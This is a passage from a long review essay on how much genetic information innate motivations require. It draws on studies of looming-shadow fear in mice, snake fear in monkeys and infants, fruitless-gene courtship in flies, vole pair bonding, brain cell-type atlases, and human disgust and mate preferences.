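Detecting a face also doesn't determine what an animal wants to do about it. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that eye-like shapes can make chickens go rigid, which is a defence against predators. Tests of whether a newborn follows a drawing with its eyes measure attention. They don't measure attachment to a parent, which lasts for years and involves distress at separation.

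### The overhead shadow

Mice provide a clearer case of innate fear. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), Yilmaz and Meister put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a small shelter in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared above the mouse. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's field of view in a quarter of a second, roughly as an approaching bird would, and then the expansion repeated. Most of the ten mice ran to the shelter, and the others froze. Three started running within a quarter of a second, before the disc reached its full size.

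Similar displays had much weaker effects. No mice fled within a second from a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc or a disc that darkened without growing, and none fled at all from a growing black disc shown from below. Mice fled within a second only when the disc grew at 35 degrees per second. Discs that grew ten times faster had a moderate effect with longer delays, and discs that grew ten times more slowly had none. Yilmaz and Meister used 40 mice in all, with ten for each set of comparisons, so the exact frequencies are uncertain, but the growing black disc overhead clearly had a stronger effect than the alternatives.

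These comparisons allow a rough estimate of how much information the template contains. Choosing dark over light, growing over shrinking, and above over below takes one bit each. Choosing one of four speeds, each ten times the last, takes two more. The total is 5 bits, assuming the visual system can already measure these features. This is a minimum, since mice may ignore many other displays that nobody has shown them. Even so, nothing in the template is specific to hawks. A harmless bird that swooped low enough would presumably trigger it too, but this error does the mouse little harm, like the motmot's avoidance of harmless mimics.

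Part of the detector is in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of retinal cell that responds strongly to looming but not to related forms of motion. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* lists zebrafish and locusts among the other species in which the looming test works reliably. Mice may therefore have inherited much of the response from distant ancestors, in which case selection had hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

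However, the evidence for innateness is incomplete, because Yilmaz and Meister's mice were 8 to 12 weeks old and had grown up in ordinary light. No hawk had attacked them, but laboratory mice regularly see large hands reach into their cages from above. Housing also affected the response. The laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study, and the mice at Harvard always fled, whereas some at Caltech froze. Among the 58 mice in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, some fled and then froze, while others froze immediately.

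Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, traced how the response develops. At 16 days, a few days after their eyes had opened, most mice did not flee from the disc, though some froze or startled. They fled in 18% of trials at 21 days and in 66% at 28 days, after which the rate settled at around 50%.

Narushima and colleagues then kept one group in complete darkness from day 21 to day 28. These mice fled in 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice that had spent the week in an identical box with normal lighting. They also froze more often, in 30% of trials compared with 8%. Another group followed its week in the dark with a week in normal light, but still fled in 23% of trials. Mice that had already seen the disc once, straight after their week in the dark, fled in 41% of trials a week later.

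Narushima and colleagues conclude that the escape response is not entirely innate, but their results also suggest that detecting the threat depends much less on experience than choosing how to respond does. The dark-reared mice fled or froze in 52% of trials, and the other mice in about 62%. Seeing the disc made later escapes more likely even though nothing bad had followed it, so the mice were not learning from an injury that growing shadows are dangerous. The response still counts as innate in Lorenz's sense, but it needs some experience to develop fully, so Lehrman's complaint about the word "innate" applies here too.

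### Fear, attention and readiness to learn

Experiments on snakes are harder to interpret because they can detect three different things. An animal with an innate fear avoids a snake the first time it sees one. An animal with an attention bias notices snakes sooner or looks at them longer, but doesn't necessarily dislike them. An animal with a learning bias, called *preparedness*, may be indifferent to snakes at first but learns to fear them more easily than other things. An attention bias could also cause faster learning, since animals learn more about what they look at.

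Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, tested six-month-old babies in Sweden for early signs of snake and spider fear. They measured the babies' pupils, which widen with arousal, and matched the pictures in colour, size and brightness. Among 16 babies, pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. The average was 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish, but Hoehl and colleagues suspected that arousal from the snake pictures had carried over to the fish. When they repeated the test with 32 new babies, who each saw only snakes or only fish, the averages were 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish (p = 0.04).

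In a commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Denzer (2018) points out that the pictures differed in shape and complexity, and that pupils also widen when a task is more complex. Babies might also find animals more arousing than plants. He adds that the numbers don't fit the explanation that arousal from snakes carried over to fish. If it had, the fish in the first study should have produced values close to the second study's figure for snakes. Instead, the response to snakes was as low as the response to fish.

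Arousal can also occur without fear. Hoehl and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones. Denzer cites other studies in which nine-month-olds tried to grab moving snakes on a screen and toddlers showed keen interest in a live snake and spider in cages. The pupil measurements could reflect an attention bias, but they are weak evidence of an innate fear.

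Rhesus monkeys provide better evidence because researchers can control what they have seen. Monkeys from the wild usually fear snakes intensely, but most laboratory-reared monkeys don't. Those monkeys can learn the fear by watching another monkey panic. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether they would learn to fear any object this way.

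Cook and Mineka filmed two frightened monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy snake. They edited the film so that the same behavior appeared to be a reaction to either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after these sessions, each monkey had to reach over the object to get food, while experimenters timed the reach and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

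Neither group showed fear beforehand. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more distress. The monkeys that had watched the flower version still reached over the flowers quickly. For reaching times, the interaction between group, test and object had an F value of 6.85 and a partial eta squared of 0.26, meaning it explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after setting aside the other effects.

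A second experiment, with 20 more monkeys, replaced the snake with a toy crocodile and the flowers with a toy rabbit. Every monkey saw both toys on film, with the model terrified of one and calm with the other. Monkeys that saw a model fear the crocodile became afraid of it, but those that saw a model fear the rabbit became afraid of neither toy (partial eta squared = 0.40). This result makes it unlikely that monkeys simply learn to fear animals more easily than plants. It also rules out that a frightening film makes monkeys wary of any reptile they have recently seen.

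In a related experiment that Cook and Mineka describe, monkeys learned at fairly similar rates whether flowers or toy snakes signalled a reward. The flowers were also brighter than the snakes, at least to human eyes. An attention bias is therefore not enough to explain the fear learning, and snakes seem to be easier to connect with fear in particular.

It remains unclear how specific that connection is. The toys did not move, smell or feel slimy, so the monkeys must have responded to shape or surface. But Cook and Mineka did not test a rope, a stick or a harmless reptile. They suggest trying turtles, which have probably never preyed on monkeys. They also can't say whether the reaction to the crocodile evolved separately or spread from a template for snakes, and they had little evidence that crocodiles had ever been important predators of rhesus monkeys. The filmed monkeys were looking at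 snakes, so their behaviour may also have contained something specific to snakes. Observers might then have found the same behaviour less convincing beside a rabbit.

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), Ohman and Mineka proposed that people and other primates have an evolved fear module. They think it responds automatically to ancient dangers, resists conscious control and depends on a dedicated circuit centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Human experiments provide some support. After researchers pair pictures with mild electric shocks, people's skin responses to pictures of snakes and spiders tend to fade more slowly than their responses to flowers and mushrooms. But Cook and Mineka note that some attempts to reproduce this effect failed, and that adults have heard about snakes all their lives.

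The best-known example of a learning bias comes from a 1966 experiment in which John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a tube that flashed and clicked whenever they drank. Some rats then received an electric shock, while others became ill from X-rays or a toxic salt. When the experimenters later tested the flavour separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour, and the rats that had been shocked avoided the light and noise. A general tendency to notice one cue more than the other can't explain this, because each cue was easy to associate with one kind of harm and hard to associate with the other. The adult rats could have learned this bias from earlier meals, so the experiment alone doesn't show that it is innate. But it is what we would expect natural selection to produce, since food often causes illness and rarely causes sudden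 pain.

Learning biases like these need little genetic information compared with the range of dangers they cover. A rat that readily connects illness with taste doesn't have to inherit a list of poisons, and it can learn to avoid one that none of its ancestors met. A monkey that learns from its companions doesn't have to avoid snakes in a place where none are dangerous. But animals with these biases can also learn the wrong thing. The rats that X-rays had made ill avoided the flavoured water, although it had done them no harm.

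## Genetic and brain-circuit experiments on mating and parental care

Rearing experiments can show that a motivation develops without teaching, but not how the genome produces it. To study that, biologists change a gene, or silence or stimulate a group of neurons, and watch what the animal does. Some of these changes switch on most of a courtship ritual or turn an attraction into an aversion. A small change can have such a large effect only in an animal that already has the necessary circuits, so these results don't show that the motivation itself takes very little genetic information.

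### One gene and a courtship ritual

A male fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*) courts a female by following her, tapping her abdomen with a foreleg, singing by vibrating a wing, licking her genitals and trying to copulate. Females don't do this. The difference depends largely on a gene called *fruitless*, which both sexes have. Cells copy the gene into RNA, then splice the RNA (cut and rejoin it) before making protein from it. In females, another protein alters the splicing so that the RNA contains an early stop signal, which prevents them from making a working version of the male-type protein, FruM. Males lack that splicing protein, so about 2% of their neurons make full-length FruM, which controls the activity of other genes.

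Demir and Dickson (2005), in *fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, altered the *fruitless* gene so that flies spliced its RNA in either the male way or the female way, whatever their sex. Males needed male splicing to court normally. Females with male splicing courted other females, and also courted males engineered to produce female pheromones, the chemical signals flies use to recognise each other. Demir and Dickson concluded that the splicing of one gene specifies "essentially all aspects of a complex innate behavior".

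Later work suggests that this claim was too strong. According to *The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate*, these females court less than males do and don't attempt to copulate. In one set of recordings, only 29 of 61 females courted and sang enough for researchers to analyse their song, which was highly abnormal. A second gene, *doublesex*, also contributes. Ishii and colleagues found that it specifies neurons that let a fly carry out courtship, while *fruitless* strengthens courtship towards females (abstract in Neuroscience News, *How genes control courtship and aggression*). If so, *fruitless* has more to do with the motivation to court, and *doublesex* with the ability to act on it.

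In *The role of fruitless in specifying courtship behaviors across divergent Drosophila species*, Baker, Guan and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of edit in *Drosophila virilis*, deleting the part of *fruitless* where the female splicing protein binds so that females made FruM. The ancestors of *D. virilis* separated from those of *D. melanogaster* almost 60 million years ago. Both sexes of *D. virilis* sing. Males vibrate one wing, and females answer by vibrating both.

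One edited copy of the gene is enough to make *D. melanogaster* females court, but *D. virilis* females with one copy showed very little male courtship and never sang the male song. Females with two copies tapped and licked other females about as much as males did, and sang the male song in 8 of 24 pairings. The song's rhythm was nearly normal, with gaps between pulses only 1 to 2 milliseconds longer than in a male's song, but they sang almost ten times less than males. They could still sing the female song when a male courted them.

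Male *D. virilis* with only one working copy of *fruitless* courted almost normally, but one copy is not enough in a female. The effect of the switch therefore seems to depend on other differences between the sexes as well as on the species. Baker and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that the species differed because the edited genes produced different amounts of FruM.

### How much information a switch contains

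Specifying a single-base substitution in the human genome takes about 33 bits, because each of the 3 billion bases can be replaced with one of three others, which gives 9 billion possible changes ($\log_2(9 \times 10^9) \approx 33$). The figure is lower for a fly, whose genome is smaller. A human mutation that has no effect, or one that kills the embryo, also takes 33 bits to specify, so the figure does not measure how much information the resulting behaviour contains.

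What matters is the difference between $K(x \mid m)$, the description length of a motivation $x$ given the existing machinery $m$, and $K(x)$, its length from scratch. The two are related by

$$K(x) \le K(m) + K(x \mid m) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Experiments with *fruitless* show that $K(x \mid m)$ can be tiny when $m$ includes a nearly complete set of courtship circuits. They don't measure $K(m)$.

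The *fruitless* protein FruM alters the presence, shape or connections of more than 60 types of neuron in the central brain, according to research summarised by Interactive Fly, an online guide to fly genes. The genes that shape those neurons must respond to FruM in the right way, and each of those responses also had to evolve. FruM also has at least three forms. *Cellular and Behavioral Functions of fruitless Isoforms in Drosophila Courtship* (von Philipsborn, Jörchel and colleagues, 2014) found that most of the relevant cells make all three, but that each form has its own function. Males without one particular form could not copulate, lacked one part of the courtship song and sang only when they could see.

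Even the "single gene" is large. *Genetic Control of Courtship Behavior in the Housefly* gives its length as about 150,000 bases, with four points where copying into RNA can start and 18 variants of the RNA. At 2 bits per base, the gene could hold up to 300,000 bits. It probably holds far less, but more than the one bit that separates male splicing from female.

The two fly species also give a fairly direct test of whether the edit specifies the courtship song. *D. virilis* females with the edit sang a song very close to that of *D. virilis* males, while Baker and colleagues found that *D. melanogaster* females with the edit extended their wings without producing a proper song. An edit that specified the song should have produced similar songs in both species, so the details of the song must come from other parts of the genome, or from parts of *fruitless* that the edit did not change.

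Nobody has counted how much genetic information the courtship motivation itself requires, but the amount lies somewhere between the few bits of the switch and the information needed to specify the whole fly. It includes the information for any neurons and connections used only in courtship, but not for legs, wings and eyes, which a fly needs whether or not it courts.

### Turning attraction into aversion

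Comparing closely related species comes closer to showing what selection has to change to produce a different motivation. *D. melanogaster* and *Drosophila simulans* separated 2 to 3 million years ago and often meet in the wild. If they mate, their offspring die or are sterile, so males of both species benefit from courting only their own females. *D. melanogaster* females carry a pheromone called 7,11-heptacosadiene (7,11-HD) on their skin, and *D. simulans* females don't. The pheromone encourages *D. melanogaster* males to court and discourages *D. simulans* males.

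Seeholzer, Seppo and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of a central neural circuit underlies Drosophila mate preferences*, looked for where in the nervous system the two responses diverge. Males taste the pheromone with their forelegs. When the researchers removed the ends of the forelegs, males of both species still courted vigorously but no longer preferred females of their own species. The sensory neurons responded the same way in both species. The researchers then used optogenetics, engineering these neurons to fire in response to light, so that they could activate them without any pheromone. This made *D. melanogaster* males court more and *D. simulans* males court less.

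Further into the brain, a group of neurons called P1 starts courtship. Activating them made *D. simulans* males court almost anything, including *D. melanogaster* females and a 2 mm magnet moving in a circle. The pheromone signal reaches P1 by two routes. One group of neurons excites P1 directly and also excites a second group, which inhibits P1. Both species had both groups, and each group responded similarly across species to the taste of a *D. melanogaster* female. But when the researchers stimulated the first group directly, P1 became active only in *D. melanogaster*.

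When Seeholzer and colleagues then cut the inhibitory neurons' fibres with a laser, the same stimulation excited P1 in *D. simulans* as well, though less than in *D. melanogaster*. A drug that weakens inhibition had a similar effect. The two species apparently have the same circuit with different strengths of excitation and inhibition, although Seeholzer and colleagues note that other inputs to P1 may also contribute.

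This is better evidence than *fruitless* that a motivation can take little genetic information to specify, because it concerns a difference that actually evolved. Given the circuit, the direction of the response takes about one bit to describe. Selection only had to change how strongly existing cells affect one another, not build a new detector or a new kind of courtship. There was also plenty of time for this change. If flies have ten generations a year, 2 million years is 20 million generations, enough for 200,000 bits even at a hundredth of a bit per generation.

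However, a one-bit difference in behaviour may need many changes to DNA. *The Genetics of Male Pheromone Preference Difference* reports progress in locating the parts of the genome responsible, but describes the molecular changes behind the altered connections as unknown. More recently, *Strain variation identifies a neural substrate for behavioral evolution in Drosophila* found that males from different strains of *D. melanogaster* also differ in how selective they are, and that these differences match the responses of P1 rather than those of the sensory neurons. A population can therefore contain variation in this preference, which selection could act on without new mutations.

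Males can't check whether a female could bear them fertile young, so their preference is precise in the wild only because the pheromone is a reliable proxy. When researchers perfume a *D. simulans* female with 7,11-HD, *D. melanogaster* males find her attractive and males of her own species don't. *D. simulans* males also don't seem to need a special signal from their own females. Without the gene they use to detect 7,11-HD, they courted females of both species equally. Their choice of mate comes from a broad attraction to flies and an aversion to one chemical, which is probably easier to specify than a description of the right female.

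### Pair bonds and care of the young

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting bonds with their mates. A bonded vole huddles with its partner and attacks strangers of the opposite sex. The closely related meadow voles don't form such bonds. In the wild, trappers caught pairs of prairie voles together more often than expected by chance, but caught meadow voles alone.

For decades, the most likely explanation seemed to involve the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin and the receptors through which they affect neurons. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in brain areas involved in reward, such as the nucleus accumbens, than montane voles, another species that doesn't bond. In montane voles, the receptors are concentrated in areas that control sexual behaviour. *The prairie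 vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* summarises experiments on both hormones. Infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. In males, blocking one type of vasopressin receptor before mating could prevent both the preference and the aggression towards strangers. Reducing the number of these receptors in the ventral pallidum, another part of the reward system, also impaired the preference.

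These results suggested that evolution could produce a pair bond by changing where the brain makes a receptor, which might need only a small genetic change. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested part of this idea by disabling the oxytocin receptor gene. They used CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to produce three mutations, the smallest of which inserted a single base. Voles with two copies of any of these mutations had no working oxytocin receptors.

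Each vole lived for seven days with an unfamiliar normal animal of the opposite sex. The researchers then tethered the partner and a stranger in separate places and let the test vole move freely between them. They tested 106 voles without the receptor. Like normal voles, males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers. They also attacked strangers more than partners, except in the males of one line, where the difference was not significant but the group had only eight animals.

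Berendzen and colleagues discuss several ways to reconcile this with the earlier findings. The drugs may have affected receptors other than their target. Oxytocin can also act through a vasopressin receptor, so either receptor might be enough. Voles that never had the oxytocin receptor may also have compensated for its absence as they developed, whereas the earlier experiments interfered with adults. The researchers found no compensating increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not exclude subtler changes. Removing the receptor from the brains of adult voles would help decide between these explanations. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a new tool that alters gene activity in adults without cutting their DNA, which could be useful for similar tests.

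The vole experiment shows that it is hard to tell from the effect of a single gene how much genetic information a motivation requires. A small change to *fruitless* has a large effect because most of the machinery for courtship is already there, so the gene does not contain all the instructions for courtship. Losing the whole oxytocin receptor gene has little effect on bonding, perhaps because another gene can do the same job, so the receptor may still contribute to bonding in a normal vole.

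Berendzen and colleagues also tested parental care. Prairie vole mothers and fathers both spend long periods huddling over their pups and licking them. The 33 parents without the receptor spent about as much time in the nest and in contact with their pups as normal parents did. Some groups were small, including one of five mothers, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Fewer of the mutant mothers' pups survived to weaning, and the survivors were lighter. The mothers' nipples were less swollen, which suggests that they mainly had trouble releasing milk rather than a lack of interest in the pups.

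The same loss is much more serious in laboratory mice. Mothers without the receptor release no milk, and all their pups die within about a day. One possible reason is that nursing and parenting depend on different pathways in the two species. Another is that laboratory mice are inbred, while the researchers regularly bred their voles with wild ones, and a more varied genome may offer more ways to compensate for a missing gene. Oxytocin can still promote care even if some animals can do without its receptor. Berendzen and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating the oxytocin neurons of virgin female mice led them to retrieve pups, as mothers do.

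Bonding and parental care also differ in what determines their targets. As in chick imprinting, a vole learns the details of its mate through experience, so the genome doesn't have to contain them. The vole comes to prefer one individual, which is a more specific target than any template could pick out. Care for pups seems to be less selective. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that female voles given extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens behaved more parentally towards unfamiliar pups. Caring for any nearby pup would usually benefit a mother's own young, since those are the pups in her nest, and she would not need to recognise them.

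### Counting types of neuron

Experiments that change one gene or one connection don't show how much machinery there is in total, but maps of the brain's cells give a rough indication. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells and sort the cells into types accordingly. In 2023, several teams published such atlases of the whole mouse brain, with thousands of cell types. Asterisk cites one of these studies in support of Byrnes's theory.

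In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) review the atlases and propose an explanation for the findings. The atlases show the greatest variety of neurons deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which one had estimated might have as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum each consist largely of the same types throughout, with modest local variations.

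Chen and Macosko describe the contrast as two scaling laws. If a region has $N$ neurons and $T$ types of neuron, then

$$T \propto N^a.$$

In the regions they call the learning subsystem, $a$ is well below 1, so a region with many more neurons has only a few more types. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, which they call the steering subsystem, they put $a$ above 1, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. For example, using invented values, doubling the neurons would raise the number of types by 15% if $a$ were 0.2 and by 130% if it were 1.2.

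Chen and Macosko follow Byrnes's division of the brain and argue that general learning can use the same cells everywhere. The steering regions, by contrast, have to handle many unrelated problems, each with its own inputs and outputs. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of head muscles to contract in order while the animal is not breathing in. Chen and Macosko compare this to the part of a company's software that deals with tax codes and other arbitrary rules, which programmers have to write out case by case. In their view, the steering subsystem also acts as the brain's reward function, with a long list of separate things that feel good or bad.

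Some experiments support that last step. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. Doctors have also reported sudden despair, shame and extreme generosity in patients whose midbrain or hypothalamus they stimulated. These findings link certain cells to certain drives, but they don't establish that most of the variety exists for the sake of drives, and the case reports concern only a few patients.

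Other explanations could account for the same counts. The brainstem controls breathing, swallowing and other bodily functions, so many of its cell types may have nothing to do with reward. The variety may also partly reflect brain development, if neurons that form in different parts of the embryo keep different patterns of gene activity without using them for different purposes. The method may also underestimate the variety of the cortex, because an atlas based on gene activity would count two neurons with the same active genes as one type even if they had different connections. Specialised mechanisms in the cortex could therefore differ in their wiring instead of their cell types, which leaves room for the view that Byrnes associates with Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby. The thalamus is another difficulty, because it is among the regions with the greatest variety but Chen and Macosko don't list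 it as part of the steering subsystem.

The preprint is also not independent support for Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. Chen also worked on the 2023 study. The count is better supported than their interpretation of it, because several atlases show the greatest variety in the same places.

*D. simulans* and *D. melanogaster* males respond in opposite ways to the same pheromone, though they appear to use the same types of neuron. Selection can evidently change a motivation by adjusting connections, without adding cell types. Chen and Macosko, by contrast, say that the steering subsystem changes through the evolution of new cell types, which takes a long time. Counting cell types would miss a change in connections, so the count is not a good measure of how many motivations an animal has or how specific they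 are.

If their interpretation is right, selection installed a great many specific drives despite its low bandwidth, which supports the case against bandwidth as the limit. But it weakens the part of that case that relies on the machinery being compact, because a list of arbitrary rules has no short summary. Suppose that a mouse has 5,000 types of neuron and that each took 1,000 bits to specify. Both numbers are guesses, but they give a total of 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, which would fit easily into the 7.5 megabytes that Yudkowsky allows for the wiring of the human brain. At one bit per generation, selection could supply this in 5 million generations. At a hundredth of a bit per generation, it would need 500 million, twice the rough estimate of 250 million generations since brains first evolved. If most new types began as slightly altered copies of old ones, selection would have to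 supply only the differences, which could take far fewer bits.

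## Human studies of disgust, mate choice, kinship and care

Researchers can't raise a child in isolation to find out what it fears or wants, so they have looked for substitutes for this deprivation experiment. Tests on newborns come closest, but they can only detect motivations that already work at birth. Surveys in many countries can show that people everywhere share a preference, but not that it is innate, because some experiences are also universal, such as being told by adults what not to touch.

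Natural experiments use unusual customs that separate things that normally go together, such as growing up with someone and being related to them. Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people, which is easy to confuse with how much genes contribute to a motivation that everyone has.

### Disgust

Babies react to bitter tastes from birth. In *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities*, 23 newborns tasted water, sugar and two bitter substances, urea and quinine. Observers scored videos of their faces without knowing what each baby had tasted. Some facial movements appeared with every liquid, but others consistently accompanied a particular taste and appeared more often when the solution was stronger.

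According to *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?*, babies are born liking sweet tastes and rejecting bitter ones, and they learn all their other taste preferences through exposure. Bitterness is an imperfect proxy for poison, since coffee and many vegetables are bitter but harmless.

Even newborns have had some experience of flavours. Peter Hepper reported in 1995 that newborns did not recoil from the smell of garlic if their mothers had often eaten it late in pregnancy. But this kind of learning makes a baby accept a flavour, so it would not explain why babies reject bitterness.

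*The development and initial findings of a DISGUST scale* separates distaste, a reflex that makes a person spit out things that taste bad, such as bitter food, from disgust, which mainly stops them from putting something in their mouth at all. Disgust must therefore respond to the sight, smell or feel of things that may carry disease. It can also spread by contact, so a clean glass becomes disgusting after a cockroach walks over it.

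Young children show surprisingly little disgust. For *The child's conception of food* (1986), Rozin, Hammer and colleagues offered 54 children between 16 months and five years old more than 30 things to eat, including a grasshopper, hair, paper and dish soap. In the youngest group, aged up to 29 months, 55% were willing to put imitation faeces made of peanut butter and strong cheese in their mouths.

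One explanation is that children can't find contamination disgusting until they understand that germs cause illness and that something can remain on an object when they can no longer see it. *Children's Response to Adult Disgust Elicitors* (Stevenson, Oaten and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 96 children aged 2 to 16. The experimenter showed each child a filthy sock, ice cream covered in ketchup, a jar of mealworms and several other unpleasant things, and recorded whether the child would touch or taste them. He also put the child's favourite sweet on the bottom of a brand-new potty and asked whether the child still wanted to eat it.

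Eleven of the younger children showed no understanding of either idea, but they avoided the disgusting things as much as 40 children of similar age who had some understanding. They were also about as likely to eat the sweet from the potty (7 of the 11 did, and 26 of the 40). Disgust therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing about germs.

The youngest group, who averaged two and a half years old, already avoided the sock and the ice cream. But Stevenson and colleagues counted any reluctance reliably above zero as avoidance, and they did not offer the children a clean, harmless object that was unfamiliar, so some toddlers may have just been wary of strange things. The contamination response was also weak at every age. About a quarter of the youngest children refused the sweet, and only half of the teenagers did. Refusing was arguably a mistake, because nobody had ever used the potty.

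Parents may teach children some of their disgust. Among the youngest children, those who refused the sweet had parents who made more disgusted faces during the session. Stevenson and colleagues took this as a sign of teaching, partly because an early twin study had found that disgust sensitivity was barely heritable. But Sherlock, Zietsch and colleagues (2016), in *The Quantitative Genetics of Disgust Sensitivity*, studied more than 1,000 female twins and attributed about half of the variation in disgust to genes. Children may therefore resemble their parents because they inherited the same sensitivity, copied the faces, or both.

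Physical reactions to disgusting things may develop later than avoidance of them. For *Children aged 5–13 years show adult-like disgust avoidance, but not proto-nausea* (2024), Alladin, Berry and colleagues showed about 40 children pairs of pictures, one disgusting and one neutral. The children glanced at the disgusting picture first and then looked mostly at the neutral one, as adults do. In adults, disgusting pictures also weaken the stomach's normal rhythm of about three contractions a minute, and a drug that steadies this rhythm reduces avoidance. The study found no such weakening in the children.

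Alladin and colleagues suggest that children may first avoid disgusting things because their parents tell them to, and only later feel disgust in their bodies. They acknowledge that the pictures may have been too mild to affect the stomach. The comparison adults came from earlier studies, so differences in procedure could also have affected the comparison.

*Evolution, development, and the emergence of disgust* (2014) argues that disgust does not reliably emerge until age five or later. If disgust evolved to keep people from swallowing pathogens, it should appear when children are most at risk, from about three to five years old, so a later onset would cast doubt on that explanation. The results for two-year-olds in Stevenson and colleagues weaken this objection, but the results with imitation faeces support it.

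A motivation can develop late without being learned. Sexual attraction appears at puberty, and few people would say it has to be taught. Adults also choose toddlers' food and clean up around them, so selection for disgust at that age may have been weaker than the risk of infection suggests.

### Which parts of disgust people share

The largest survey of adults came from Valerie Curtis, Robert Aunger and Tamer Rabie, who put photographs on the BBC's website and asked visitors to rate each from 1 (not disgusting) to 5 (very disgusting). The photographs came in pairs that looked as alike as possible, except that one contained a sign of disease (Curtis 2004, *That's Disgusting! Thank Goodness*). One pair showed identical towels, one with a yellow-brown stain and the other with a blue stain. Another showed the same man looking healthy in one photograph and feverish and spotty in the other.

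LSHTM's *Survey shows disgust emotion evolved to safeguard humans from disease* (2004) reports that more than 40,000 people had rated pictures for disgust by the time the results appeared. In each pair of pictures, people in every region of the world found the one with a sign of disease more disgusting. A yellow-brown stain scored more than twice as high as a blue one. A louse scored higher than a wasp, although a wasp sting hurts more than a louse bite. Disgust therefore seems to track the risk of infection rather than harm in general.

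The pairs are good evidence that adult disgust is precise, but much weaker evidence of where it comes from. All the participants had learned what a yellow-brown stain on a towel probably is. As with fears of snakes and spiders, adults' answers reflect a lifetime of hearing about the subject. According to Pamoja Education's *Disgust and evolutionary psychology*, the respondents were also self-selected and mostly European.

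Disgust also depends on who is involved. When the survey asked people who they would least like to share a toothbrush with, the postman came first, followed by the boss, a television weatherman, a sibling, a best friend and a partner. Curtis suggests that people already share germs with those close to them and so have less to fear. But people may equally have got used to their partners. *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation* cites evidence that medical staff and people who work with corpses are less easily disgusted by what they handle. It also reports that parents' disgust declines, but only after they begin to wean their children.

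Some triggers of disgust vary between cultures. *Disgust and Contamination*, which compares Ghana with the United States, lists faeces and incest as universal triggers but eating insects or blood as disgusting only in some places. *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* gives a longer list of apparently universal triggers, including bodily wastes, spoiled food and signs of sickness, but says nobody had surveyed them systematically across cultures.

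The rejection of bitter tastes is the part of disgust most likely to be innate. The rest looks more like the preparedness of Garcia and Koelling's rats, which easily learned to connect a flavour with illness. Children everywhere may find it easy to learn disgust for faeces and pus, while their culture determines whether they also learn it for insects. But no experiment like Cook and Mineka's with monkeys has tested whether children learn disgust more easily for faeces than for something harmless.

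With such a readiness, the genome would only have to mark a few smells and textures as likely sources of disgust. People would learn from others which particular things are disgusting, though they could also learn to be disgusted by a nutritious insect.

### What people say they want in a partner

In 1989, the psychologist David Buss published *Sex Differences in Human Mate Preferences*, a survey of about 10,000 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Participants rated how much they valued 18 characteristics in a partner. Women valued good financial prospects more than men did in 36 of the 37 samples. Men preferred younger partners and women preferred older ones in all 37.

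Other preferences varied widely between countries. People in China considered it very important that a partner had never had sex, whereas people in Sweden hardly cared. The universal differences between men and women were also limited, since both sexes valued kindness and intelligence more than looks or money.

*Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (2020) repeated the test with new data from 14,399 people. Buss co-wrote it, so it was not entirely independent. Men again preferred attractive, young partners more strongly than women did, and women more strongly preferred older partners with money.

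The survey also compared two explanations. Evolutionary psychologists argue that a woman's fertility depends more on her age, while a man can contribute more by providing resources, so selection gave the sexes different preferences. Biosocial role theory attributes the differences to men's and women's positions in society. If women have few ways to earn money, they have good reason to want a partner with a good income. This theory predicts that the differences will shrink as the sexes become more equal.

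*Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* found that partners were closer in age in more gender-equal countries, but that neither gender equality nor the prevalence of disease robustly predicted other preferences or the sex differences in them. This is evidence against the role theory, but it isn't decisive, because men earn more than women on average almost everywhere, so the survey had no society in which the roles were equal or reversed.

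### What people choose

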